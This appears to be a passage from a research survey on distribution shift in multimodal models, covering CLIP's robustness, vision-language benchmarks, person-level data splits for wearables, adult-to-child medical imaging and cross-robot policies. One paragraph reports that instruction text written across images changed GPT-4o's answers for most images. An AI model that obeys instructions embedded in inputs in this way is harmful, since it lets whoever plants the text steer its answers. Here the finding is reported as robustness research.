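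| Model | EPIC-Kitchens | HAC | Humans | Animals | Cartoons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, convolutional | 59.78% | 68.93% | 75.91% | 77.48% | 53.40% |
| ERM, transformer | 56.01% | 74.73% | 89.42% | 83.46% | 51.31% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 32.95% | 91.08% | 93.84% | 95.45% | 83.94% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 39.71% | 74.66% | 77.89% | 75.00% | 71.10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 35.69% | 87.03% | 86.59% | 91.47% | 83.02% |
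| Oracle | 71.05% | 92.81% | 92.75% | 97.16% | 88.53% |

On HAC, CLIP came within two points of the oracle and beat the best specialised method by 20 points. Stronger encoders alone do not explain this, because ERM with transformers came within 5 points of CLIP on humans but was 33 points behind on cartoons. CLIP most likely did so well because its web training images include many cartoons and animals with captions that name what they are doing, so HAC probably does not test CLIP on unseen domains.

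The low scores on the kitchen data are harder to interpret. ERM had trained on labelled clips of the same eight actions in two other kitchens, whereas CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL had only the names of the actions. CLIP scored between 30 and 34 per cent in all three kitchens, and there is no familiar kitchen for comparison, so the result does not show that a shift caused the low scores. The task itself may be too hard for CLIP, which learned from still images, because a single frame of someone opening a drawer can look the same as one of someone closing it. Fine-tuning CLIP on the same two source kitchens would make the comparison with ERM fair.

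Neither comparison provides much evidence about joint shift. Dong's group points out that these models do not natively accept raw audio, optical flow or vibration signals. Their success on HAC shows that broad image data can overcome a change of visual style, but it doesn't show that such data prepares a model for a change in how sound and picture go together.

### The dispute over CLIP's training data

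Much of the dispute over CLIP's robustness turns on a measure called effective robustness. More accurate models usually do better on shifted images too, so one first fits a curve $\beta$ that predicts a model's accuracy on shifted images from its accuracy on the standard ImageNet test, using models trained on ImageNet. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its distance above that curve,

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big).$$

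In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether captions affect robustness when the images are the same. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained one model on the images with this text and another on the same images with class labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, far below that of the original CLIP. Both models were weak, however. The one trained on full captions scored only 2.7 per cent on sketches, so a benefit from captions would have been hard to detect on that test.

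In their other experiment, Fang and colleagues trained a CLIP model on nearly 15 million captioned images. It scored 37.9 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 19.9 per cent on shifted tests. They also trained a model on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11 per cent of images whose caption contained exactly one class name. This model used hardly any language, and it scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 per cent on the shifted tests. They concluded that captions help indirectly, by making it easy to collect diverse images without labelling them by hand.

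The training images might explain CLIP's robustness simply because some were very similar to the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tested this on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. For each test sketch, the researchers removed every training image that was more similar to it than its closest match in ImageNet, which eliminated 8.3 million of about 200 million images. After retraining, accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.21 to 44.78 per cent. The curve for ImageNet models predicted about 14 per cent, so the effective robustness was still about 31 points.

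A year later, much of the same team reached a different conclusion. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, noticed that removing near-copies of the test images left millions of other drawings and paintings in the training set. A model could still learn what sketches look like from a sketch of a cat. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from drawings, paintings and similar "renditions", and used them to select 57 million images that were almost certainly photographs.

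| Training set (57 million images each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99% | 39.58% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on them and none on photographs. The ratio between the first and last rows was similar for training sets from 4 to 57 million images, so adding more photographs did not close the gap. The 2023 measurement is still valid, but it ruled out only near-copies of the test images as the main cause of CLIP's good performance. Training on images with the same style but other content was enough for CLIP to do well.

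This settles most of the dispute in favour of the training images. Kempf and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers also became more robust when trained on more styles, but CLIP models consistently outperformed them, so captions and the contrastive loss may also contribute, as the UCLA group proposed. All of these tests changed only the images, so they don't show how diverse training data affects robustness to shifts in the text or in the relation between text and image.

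Fine-tuning does not easily make up for gaps in the pretraining data. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured how closely CLIP matched each test image with its class name before they fine-tuned it with domain-generalisation methods. After fine-tuning, accuracy was nearly perfect on the best-matched images and close to zero on the worst-matched. Recent methods did no better than older ones on the poorly matched images. Some of these images may be hard for any model, so gaps in the pretraining data may not explain all of the failures.

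How a developer fine-tunes the model still matters. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), a new method called CLIP-DCA consistently did better than standard fine-tuning, especially on data far from the training distribution. Forcing the whole image encoder to ignore the domain did worse than standard fine-tuning, possibly because the encoder lost useful features from pretraining.

### Tests of newer models

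CLIP (2021) and Qwen2.5-VL (2025) are well behind today's models. Most tests of newer models shift only the image or only the text.

Earlier work on combined shifts within images includes *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which compared 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test sets. One of its shifts makes an object's colour predict its shape in training but not in testing, and another introduces colours that never occurred in training. Two shifts together were usually harder than one, but when one was much harder than the other, the easier one added little difficulty. Simple augmentation gave the best overall results, which fits the coverage view. Pretrained models, including CLIP and LLaVA, did well on simple synthetic images but much worse on complex real ones. These results do not carry over directly to separate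 modalities, because a single image offers no second sensor as a backup.

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, changed images and questions in ways that should not affect the answer. They moved images sideways by up to 16 pixels, cropped or rotated them slightly, and rephrased the questions. On a set of questions about everyday photographs, Qwen2.5-VL 7B kept the same answer through all the image changes for 64 per cent of samples, and through all the rephrasings for more than 60 per cent. It kept the same answer through both sets of changes for about half the samples. If the two kinds of instability were independent, that figure would be only about 40 per cent, so samples that are unstable under image changes tend to be unstable under rephrasing too. However, they tested the changes separately and did not report what happens when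 a moved image is paired with a rephrased question.

They also tested two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 560 images. Small sideways movements changed at least one answer for 19 per cent of images with GPT-4o and 17 per cent with Gemini. Red text written across the image changed at least one of GPT-4o's answers for 92 per cent of images. Some of this text was an instruction to give a particular answer, so the result reflects the model's tendency to follow instructions inside images as much as its sensitivity to a visual shift.

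*BRUCE* (2026), an August study of scientific questions with corrupted images, tests more recent models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It finds that accuracy on clean images does not reliably predict robustness. Its chemistry questions are poorly suited to measuring shift because accuracy is low even on clean images. GPT-4.1 had one of the best clean scores, at 21.74 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero, so its accuracy could not fall when the images were corrupted. *BRUCE* attributes the zero to difficulty, but even guessing should get some multiple-choice questions right, so the answer format or the scoring may be at fault. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a larger study from March, also tests only image corruption, and questions the common assumption that stronger distortion always makes a question harder.

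*When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) tests prompts that include a sentence unrelated to the image. The added sentence generally lowered accuracy and made models more likely to give negative answers, especially when the prompt introduced it as a caption that might be related to the image. Adding such a sentence changes both the text and its relation to the image. One could isolate the effect of the relation by comparing images paired with their own captions to the same images with those captions shuffled.

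*TokenSwap* (2026) replaces words in a question with matching pictures, which moves information from text to images. Every model became less accurate. The mean accuracy gap was 8.3 per cent for Claude, among the smallest, and often more than 35 per cent for two families of open models. Models trained to reason step by step had smaller gaps, but changing the prompt did not help. Current models therefore do not use the same content equally well in both modalities, which limits how far one modality can replace the other.

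Sometimes a model should recognise that a question and an image do not belong together. *MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents more than 41,000 pairs of images and questions with eight types of shift. The model should decline to answer if the shift affects the subject of the question, and answer as usual otherwise. Models still struggled to do both. This benchmark comes closer to testing the dependence between question and image than image corruption does, because the right response depends on how the two fit together.

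*Majorization-Guided Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models under Modality-Specific Shift* has the design best suited to studying joint shift. It tests corrupted images, altered class prompts and both together, which allows a comparison of the joint loss with the sum of the separate losses. However, its joint condition uses only the strongest image corruption, and the models choose among fixed class prompts instead of writing free answers. Oh and colleagues tested free answers under crossed shifts, but with the older LLaVA models.

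No published study appears to have done the same with the leading models of late 2026. In *Shift Happens*, from a 2026 conference session, Ni and Goyal still listed as an open question how models degrade when visual or textual inputs shift. This is hard to test on commercial models because their developers seldom disclose the training data, so outside researchers cannot tell which conditions are new to a model. Recordings made by private sensors after a model's training ended would be a safer test than another collection of public images.

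## Tests on new users and on patients of other ages

Two of *MultiBench*'s three proposals concern emotion recognition for new users and diagnosis for patients of different ages. In most experiments so far, the new domain was a kitchen, a drawing style or a motor speed. People add a difficulty because each person usually contributes many recordings, which are far more like each other than like anyone else's. Recordings made after a model's training ended can still show a person who appeared in the training data.

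### How a random split leaks identity

Suppose that 40 people wear a sensor for several weeks and that half of them are depressed throughout. A researcher cuts the recordings into thousands of short windows and puts a random 80 per cent of the windows into the training set. Everyone then appears in both the training and the test data. A model that recognises people by their walking pace or sleeping hours can repeat the label that went with each person in training, without learning anything about depression. If it recognises the right person in a proportion $r$ of test windows and picks someone at random otherwise, its accuracy is about

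$$r + \frac{1-r}{2}.$$

Recognising people from such data is fairly easy. In *GLOBEM Dataset*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a simple model on daily summaries of phone and wristband data to distinguish 705 "person-years", each covering one participant in one year of the study. After training on 50 days from each, it picked the right person-year 46.3 per cent of the time. At that rate, the formula gives an accuracy of 73 per cent for a model that has learned nothing about depression.

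A subject-independent split prevents this by putting all of a person's recordings in either the training set or the test set. The most thorough version, leave-one-subject-out, trains on everyone except one person, tests on that person, and repeats this for each person. This requires one training run per person, so larger studies hold out groups of people instead. Any step that uses labels, such as choosing features or settings, must also use only data from the people in the training set.

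*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) measured the effect on data from people with Parkinson's disease. Its main score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random patient gets a higher score than a random healthy person; chance is 0.5. For voice recordings, splitting by recording overstated the AUROC by 0.11 to 0.20. Splitting by person still gave an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.78, so the voice does carry some information about the disease. On a second dataset, a model that predicted symptom severity did no better on new patients than predicting the average for everyone. Age had been its dominant input, which suggests that it had mostly learned to identify patients.

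Datasets are often split in the wrong way. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) checked the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series, and found 24 whose split handles people or other sources wrongly for the task. One of them, used for recognising hand movements from muscle signals, has all five participants in both the training and test data. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) cites a review by Kapoor and Narayanan that found various kinds of data leakage in at least 294 papers from 17 disciplines.

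The right training-test split depends on how people will use the model. If the model has to identify known people, the test set must contain new recordings of people from the training set. If a phone learns from its owner for a month before making predictions, the test should also use that owner's later data. This test measures the effect of change over time and does not estimate accuracy for a new owner.

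### New people, rare groups and absent groups

Tests on new users and on age groups absent from training both measure domain generalisation, while a test on an age group that is rare in training measures subpopulation shift. Both age tests should use patients who weren't in the training data, because a model could otherwise do well on rare elderly patients by recognising them. Comparing new patients of a familiar age with new patients of an absent age then shows how much of the drop in performance is due to age.

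Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, use "subpopulation shift" more broadly, so that it includes groups absent from training. They describe an input $x$ by core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which reflect the label $y$, and attributes $a$, such as the patient's age group. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

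They assume that the first factor stays the same after deployment. The other two can mislead a model in four basic ways.

| Type of shift | Training data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with the label, but not in the test data | Nearly all pneumonia patients are old, and nearly all healthy ones are young |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attribute values are rare | Few patients of any kind are children |
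| Class imbalance | Some labels are rare | Few patients of any age have pneumonia |
| Attribute generalisation | Some attribute values are absent | There are no children |

The group compared ERM with 19 other algorithms on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models. The algorithms mainly helped with spurious correlations and class imbalance. For example, retraining only the final classifier on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance. It made no difference under attribute imbalance and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points when the attribute was absent from training. That last case, where the algorithms helped least, corresponds to a new user or an absent age group.

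On several datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision, which is the proportion of a class's predictions that are correct, measured for the class where that proportion is lowest. In medicine, this can mean more false alarms. Developers who do not know their patients' groups can use accuracy on the worst class to choose settings. On six datasets, stopping training when worst-class accuracy peaked gave a worst-group accuracy 1.8 points below the best attainable on average, compared with 15 points below when training stopped at peak overall accuracy.

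Each of the 12 datasets contains either images or text, so the results do not cover models that combine the two. The assumption about the first factor is also doubtful for age, because the meaning of a reading such as heart rate depends on age. Recording age as an attribute helps only if the model can learn this difference from children in the training data.

### Emotions of people outside the training data

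*Multimodal Functional Maximum Correlation for Emotion Recognition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for both kinds of split on three datasets of body signals recorded while people watched videos. DEAP provides brain activity (EEG), eye movements and skin temperature. CEAP-360VR provides skin conductance, pulse and skin temperature, and MAHNOB-HCI provides EEG, heart activity and skin conductance. The model chooses among four classes, which combine high or low arousal with pleasant or unpleasant feeling.

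The table compares two models that learn from labelled data, HyperFuseNet and EEGNet. HyperFuseNet fuses all three signals. In these tests, EEGNet receives only EEG, except on CEAP-360VR, where it receives only skin conductance.

| Dataset | Three signals, pooled windows | Three signals, new people | One signal, pooled windows | One signal, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEAP | 99.5% | 34.1% | 95.8% | 27.5% |
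| CEAP-360VR | 88.7% | 29.1% | 85.0% | 29.5% |
| MAHNOB-HCI | 95.5% | 32.0% | 92.0% | 41.0% |

Zheng and colleagues attribute such drops to differences in people's physiological baselines and responses, but part of the cause is probably the way they cut the recordings. In DEAP, each window lasts 10 seconds and a new one starts every 0.4 seconds, so neighbouring windows share 9.6 seconds of signal. If a random fifth of the windows goes into the test set, about 96 per cent of test windows have an immediate neighbour in the training set. A model can then score well by matching test windows to near-copies it was trained on. Testing on held-out videos from people whose other videos are in the training set would separate this effect from the effect of a new person.

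The scores on new people are also hard to interpret. Guessing among four equally common classes is right 25 per cent of the time, but if the classes are unequal, always choosing the most common one is right more often. A score of 34 per cent may be no better than that. In DEAP, everyone watched the same 40 videos, so the tests on new people did not include new situations. The labels come from people's own ratings, split at the midpoint of the scale, and two people with the same feeling may rate it differently, which is a form of concept shift that no sensor can fully correct for.

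Fusion did not consistently protect against a drop in performance when models were tested on new people. On MAHNOB-HCI, the fused model scored 3.5 points higher on pooled windows but 9 points lower on new people. It may have learned relations between signals that were specific to the training participants. But the fused model kept its lead on DEAP, and the two networks differ in more than their number of inputs.

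Zheng and colleagues' method, MFMC, trains encoders to capture dependence among all three signals, then classifies emotions from one signal at a time. On new people, it scored 34.6 per cent on DEAP and 44.2 per cent on MAHNOB-HCI using EEG, and 33.1 per cent on CEAP-360VR using skin conductance. These scores are mostly higher than those of competing methods, but the differences are often no larger than the variation between test groups. All three scores are far below the scores on pooled windows.

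### When face and heart go together differently

People can be alike in each modality but differ in how the modalities are related. Suppose that smiling and heart rate have a correlation of 0.6 in half of all people, who smile when excited, and −0.6 in the other half, who smile when relaxed. Each signal has the same mean and variance in everyone. The correlation in the pooled data is then zero, so a model trained on everyone may learn that the two signals are unrelated. Neither signal alone shows which group a new user belongs to, but a few minutes of unlabelled recording of both would, because estimating a correlation requires no labels.

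The published evidence for such differences is indirect. In a diagnostic analysis, Zheng and colleagues tested whether two signals together depended more strongly on the third than the better of the two did alone. With pooled windows, all three pairings contributed extra information. With a split by person, the dependence was more concentrated in particular pairings and partly redundant. Some relations between signals may therefore not carry over to other people, but Zheng and colleagues did not compare these relations between individuals.

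*CAST-Phys* (2025) contains facial videos and body signals from 61 people who watched emotional clips. Its analysis suggests that faces alone may not convey enough about spontaneous emotions and that combining modalities helps considerably. Researchers could use the dataset to estimate how face and pulse are related in each person. *CAST-Phys* also proposes extracting pulse and breathing from the facial video, which worked about as well as contact sensors. This removes the need for a wristband, but a change in lighting could disturb both modalities at once.

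Accuracy can also drop only slightly for new people. *Hypergraph Multi-Modal Learning for EEG-based Emotion Recognition in Conversation* (2025) used EEG, sound and video from 42 people in a leave-one-subject-out test. Accuracy was 73.96 per cent, only 4.25 points lower than in the paper's subject-wise test. The drop was larger with EEG alone, and the paper concludes that voices and faces compensate because they vary less between people. This supports the redundancy view, provided the inputs include the modalities that stay reliable. Testing a model with only sound and video would show whether EEG helps with new people.

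### Phones and wearables across four years

GLOBEM is a larger test of the same kind that uses everyday data. Xu's group followed 497 students at one American university for ten weeks a year between 2018 and 2021; some took part in several years. Phones recorded location, screen use, calls and nearby Bluetooth devices, while wristbands recorded steps and sleep. The task was to predict whether a student's answers to a short questionnaire indicated at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety.

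The group tested 18 algorithms. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on students with symptoms and the accuracy on students without them. A model that gives every student the same answer therefore scores 50 per cent.

| Method | Same people, later weeks | One year held out | Across the start of the pandemic | Same people, another year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for behaviour in context | 69.1% | 50.2% | 51.9% | 49.4% |
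| One model per sensor, then combined | 64.9% | 53.6% | 52.8% | 54.5% |
| ERM, convolutional network | 56.8% | 51.0% | 51.4% | 53.4% |
| Reorder | 62.6% | 54.7% | 52.5% | 57.3% |

No method did much better than chance when the test data came from another year. The method that did best on later weeks from the same people looked for combinations such as phone use at a particular place, but it lost almost all of its advantage there. Some of that advantage may have come from recognizing individual students, since a student with symptoms in March often still has them in April. Reorder, the group's own method, also trains the network to restore shuffled sequences to their original order. It beat ERM by 3.7 points with one year held out, a clear gain but far too small for practical use.

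Four domain-generalisation methods were each tested in two versions, one treating each year as a domain and the other treating each student as a domain. With one year held out, no method did better with students as domains. Training data from hundreds of students over three years were also not enough for the models to generalise well. This is some evidence against the coverage view, although students at one university are not a very varied sample.

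The test mixes the effect of new users with the effects of a new year. A held-out year includes some returning students, which should make the test easier, but it also brings changes that affect everyone. For example, daily steps fell by nearly half after the 2020 lockdown. Scores in the last column, where the people stay the same, are still low, so time and circumstances explain much of the loss. Isolating the effect of new users would require holding out students from the same year as the training data.

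*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) tested a model for detecting depression on held-out students, using phone data from StudentLife, a study of one university class. Of the 38 students with usable data, seven had symptoms of depression above the cutoff, and the model detected one of them. The AUROC for held-out students was 0.636, with a confidence interval from 0.388 to 0.858. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), was 0.163. Giving every student the overall rate of 18 per cent would have scored better, at 0.150. The model's probabilities for new students were therefore less accurate than that constant rate, which the AUROC alone would not have shown.

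Alve's results on a second dataset were much better. Wristband movement data separated 23 patients with depression from 32 healthy people with an AUROC of 0.928, and the result remained significant without the hospitalised patients. A single modality can therefore transfer to new people if the groups differ strongly. Distinguishing patients from healthy people is also easier than detecting mild symptoms among students.

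Thousands of windows from 40 people are not thousands of independent samples, even when the data are split by person. Alve simulated studies with no real relation between sensor data and illness. Tests that treated windows as independent found a "significant" relation in 70 to 80 per cent of them, even though the models never saw the test people in training. Resampling whole people reduced this to 10 to 17 per cent. Alve's own test shuffles the labels among people and reruns the entire analysis, including the choice of model, to find out how high a score can get by chance. It found a significant relation in 2.5 to 10 per cent of the studies, closer to the intended 5 per cent.

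### From adults to children

Age affects many parts of a medical record at once. A child's chest X-ray shows smaller lungs and a growing rib cage, and clinics use a lower radiation dose, which changes how the image looks. Some diseases are more common in children and others in adults. Notes about a small child often describe what the parents observed instead of what the patient reported. The relation between modalities also changes. For example, 40 breaths a minute may go with a note of "breathing comfortably" for an infant and "respiratory distress" for an adult. Doctors also order different tests for children, so different modalities are missing.

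Most tests on children cover only images. In *How are adult-trained radiology AI models faring in pediatrics?*, Carey (2025) describes a review of radiology models trained on adults and tested on children. The review found more than 2,000 articles, but only 15 qualified for full review.

In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) provide the most systematic recent comparison. They adapted eight image models to 15,000 adult chest X-rays, minus a few removed in an age check, and tested the models on adults and children. The five labels were pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung tumour, other diseases and no finding. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent for four of the models, first with only a classifier trained on top of a fixed encoder, then with the whole model trained.

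| Model and pretraining data | Adults, classifier only | Children, classifier only | Adults, whole model | Children, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, everyday photographs | 77.60 | 56.11 | 88.35 | 66.35 |
| RAD-DINO, chest X-rays | 92.26 | 79.19 | 93.15 | 78.77 |
| MedCLIP, medical images and text | 91.99 | 79.31 | 92.39 | 76.54 |
| BioViL-T, chest X-rays and reports | 80.66 | 39.23 | 87.90 | 68.16 |

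All eight models lost more than 10 points under every training scheme. Pretraining on relevant images helped but did not guarantee good results. BioViL-T's pretraining data included chest X-rays and reports, yet with a fixed encoder it scored below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing on children. Some patterns that indicated disease in adults must therefore have indicated its absence in the children's data, like the reversed faces earlier. The average score is uncertain, however, because some of the diseases are rare in children.

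The adult and child images differed in more than age. They came from different datasets, possibly with different equipment, and were labelled differently. In the adult training data, Inácio and colleagues counted a disease as present if any of three radiologists had reported it, while a single radiologist labelled each child's image. If each radiologist independently notices a faint sign half the time, it would be labelled in 87.5 per cent of cases under the first rule and 50 per cent under the second. There was also no oracle trained on children, so it is unclear how much of the gap any model could close. In an earlier study that Inácio and colleagues cite, Tang and colleagues raised the AUROC on children from 0.893 to 0.963 using unlabelled images of children, which suggests that adaptation can recover a good deal of the lost performance.

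The effect of age also varies among children. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, a scoping review, describes a model that outlines the lungs in X-rays. In the youngest of three age groups, the version trained only on children's images had an overlap score of 0.93 out of 1, while versions that used adult images scored 0.64 to 0.88. In the two older groups, training on adults worked as well or slightly better. The size of the deficit in the youngest group is uncertain, because the review also gives 0.92 as the lowest score of a model trained on adults, which conflicts with the range of 0.64 to 0.88. Even so, an average across all children could hide a failure on infants.

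*Beyond the Prompt* (Fay, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2026) tests image-text models on X-rays of adults and children. When labelled data were scarce, combining several text and image representations worked better than training-based methods, by up to 35 per cent for children on a measure of the correlation between predicted and true labels. This approach may therefore help hospitals that have few labelled images of children. But its text describes the diseases to look for and does not come from patients' notes, so the results do not show what happens when the relation between a child's image and the doctor's notes differs from that in adults.

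### Older patients and records with several modalities

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records*, tested a multimodal system on intensive-care patients in Boston. The inputs were demographic data, vital signs, chest X-rays and radiology reports from the first 24 hours. The two tasks were to predict death in hospital and to predict a stay of more than three days.

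Adding reports to the structured data raised the AUROC for death from 0.878 to 0.894, but adding images as well did not raise it further. In both tasks, the AUROC declined gradually with patients' age, whichever modalities the model used. The study included only adults, and all adult ages could occur in training, so it did not test performance on an unseen age group. Older patients' outcomes may also be harder for any model to predict, because many of these patients have several illnesses.

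*Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) comes closer to a test on groups absent from training. It trained disease classifiers on some groups of patients and tested them on others, with age bands of up to 35, 35 to 60, and over 60 years. Every model had a significant gap in at least six of nine comparisons. Training on all groups together usually gave better results, which fits the coverage view. However, these models again used only images.

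Differences in disease frequency can distort comparisons between age groups. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) therefore resamples the test set so that every group has the same size and the same proportion of sick patients. This makes the scores easier to compare, but it does not remove differences in how severe or how visible the disease is.

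Yu's group also measured fairness, in part with demographic parity, which compares how often the model predicts the outcome in each group. The value stayed stable as they added modalities. This is weak reassurance about age, because older patients in intensive care die more often, so a good model should predict death more often for them.

### Missing tests and calibration

Missing data can carry information, and that information may depend on age. Suppose that 20 per cent of patients with a cough have pneumonia, among adults and children alike. For adults, doctors order an X-ray for 90 per cent of those with pneumonia and 30 per cent of the others. An adult without an X-ray then has pneumonia with probability

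$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.7} \approx 3\%.$$

Doctors try to avoid exposing children to radiation, so they order an X-ray for only 40 per cent of those with pneumonia and 10 per cent of those without it. By the same calculation, 14 per cent of children without an X-ray have pneumonia. A model that learned from adults to treat a missing X-ray as a sign of low risk would underestimate the risk for these children by a factor of about four, even though pneumonia is equally common in both age groups and the images have not changed.

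Existing experiments do not test how age differences in missing modalities affect a model. In *The Multimodal Paradox*, Sampath, Pratheesh and colleagues (2025) hid modalities from models for emergency patients and found that both accuracy and fairness declined, even when few inputs were missing. But they hid the modalities at random, with the same probability for every patient, and compared groups by race and gender. Yu and colleagues found that X-rays contributed little in their full dataset but substantially more among patients with no missing modality, so a model's reliance on a modality depends on which tests patients have had. One could test the effect of age by hiding each modality as often as it is actually missing in each age group, then comparing the results with those from hiding it at random at the same overall rate.

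A model can also rank patients correctly and still give wrong probabilities. Calibration measures whether, for example, 40 per cent of the patients with a predicted risk of 40 per cent have the disease. The expected calibration error, one of the measures in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, sorts predictions into bins and averages the discrepancy,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

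where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$.

Suppose a disease affects 10 per cent of adults and 30 per cent of children but looks the same in both. A model calibrated on adults assigns an image a 40 per cent risk. The odds of disease before seeing the image are 3.9 times as high for a child, so a child with that image has a true risk of 72 per cent. Since the model underestimates every child's odds by the same factor, it still ranks the children correctly and the AUROC does not change.

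Neither Inácio's nor Yu's group reported calibration by age. Inácio's group did compute the F1 score, which combines precision with the proportion of cases found, at a fixed threshold of 50 per cent. For MedCLIP with a fixed encoder, it fell from 59.02 per cent on adults to 25.75 per cent on children. Poor calibration may explain part of this drop, but worse ranking and different disease frequencies also lower the score. A hospital could use the label-shift weights described at the beginning to correct the probabilities for disease frequency, but this would not be enough for children, because their images and pattern of missing tests also differ.

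## Tests on new robots

*MultiBench* proposes testing manipulation across robots. Unlike the shifts in its other two proposals, a new robot can change the form of a model's inputs and outputs as well as their distribution. A model trained on an arm with seven joints may not accept readings from an arm with six, and its commands may not fit that arm either. By contrast, a model trained on adult patients can at least accept a child's record, because the record has the same fields.

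### From pictures and words to movement

Most recent work on general-purpose robots uses vision-language-action models (VLAs). At each step, a VLA receives camera images, an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate", and the robot's state, and outputs a short sequence of movements. Roboticists call a model that controls a robot this way a policy.

*LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. Its model, LAP-3B, starts from a network already trained on images and text. It takes up to two images, each reduced to 224 by 224 pixels. The robot's state consists of the position and rotation of its hand and whether the gripper is open. The model rounds each value to one of 255 levels and adds it to the instruction as text. A smaller network, the action expert, draws on the larger one through attention and turns random noise into a sequence of hand movements. Both networks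 learn from recorded demonstrations by ERM. The system runs at 25 cycles per second.

Errors matter more for robots than for classifiers because a wrong movement changes what the cameras show next, whereas mislabeling one clip doesn't change the next clip. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA-GAUGE* that a small error in perception can therefore grow over the course of a task.

### What changes with the robot

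A new robot usually has its cameras in different places, and a different arm appears in the pictures. Its joint readings have different ranges, and there may be more or fewer of them. It can make different movements because its joints, reach and gripper differ. The link between what the cameras show and which movement works also changes. For example, turning a shoulder joint by 0.1 radians moves a hand 50 cm from the joint by 5 cm, but a hand 80 cm away by 8 cm. If the camera moves to the opposite side of the table, an object on the left of the picture is on the opposite side of the robot from before.

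Domain generalisation normally assumes that training and test data have the same form. If $P$ describes lists of seven joint angles and $Q$ lists of six, the ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$ used for reweighting has no meaning. Developers therefore choose a common format. Some pad shorter lists to the length of the longest. LAP-3B avoids joint angles by describing only the hand. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) adds a text description of the robot's arm configuration, control frequency and action space to the input.

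Robots that share an action format can still need different actions for the same task. Zha and colleagues found that earlier VLAs had little or no success on new robots, even when they used hand movements as the shared format. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) gives a geometric reason. When the viewpoint or the arm's starting pose changes, similar intentions can require very different lists of numbers.

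Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, classify shifts by what they affect. A shift is visual if the distribution of initial images changes, semantic if the instruction changes, and behavioural if an expert would act differently. Switching to a new robot is both a visual and a behavioural shift. In the terms used here, it is a simultaneous shift in images and robot state. It also brings dependence shift, because a given hand position now goes with a different picture of the arm, and concept shift, because the right action changes. The taxonomy has 22 such axes of change, but Gao's group did not test a new robot in its more than 1,600 physical trials.

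### New scenes, familiar robots and unseen robots

In robotics, "generalisation" can mean that a model works on a familiar robot in a new scene, on a robot from the training data doing a task shown only on other robots, or on a robot that never appeared in training. Only the third shows domain generalisation across robots.

*Open X-Embodiment* (2023) made large experiments with many robots possible. Its 21 participating institutions pooled more than a million recorded movements from 22 robots, so the dataset has many examples but few domains. Gao and colleagues compared a VLA trained on one robot's data with one trained on a much larger mixture from many robots. Average success under combined visual and behavioural shifts rose from 22 to 48 per cent. However, both versions had been trained on data from the test robot, and the mixture added examples as well as robots.

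Data from one robot can also improve a model's performance on another robot it has already been trained on. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), adding video of one two-armed robot raised another's average progress on unseen tasks from 38.3 to 55.4 per cent. The added video did not include the motor commands, so the improvement came from showing the model how the tasks unfold.

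Claims that a robot was "unseen" need checking, because the model may have been fine-tuned on it. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) uses the word for a humanoid robot that was absent from pretraining, but then fine-tunes the model on that robot. This is a useful measure of how quickly a model learns a new robot, but learning from examples is easier than controlling the robot without any.

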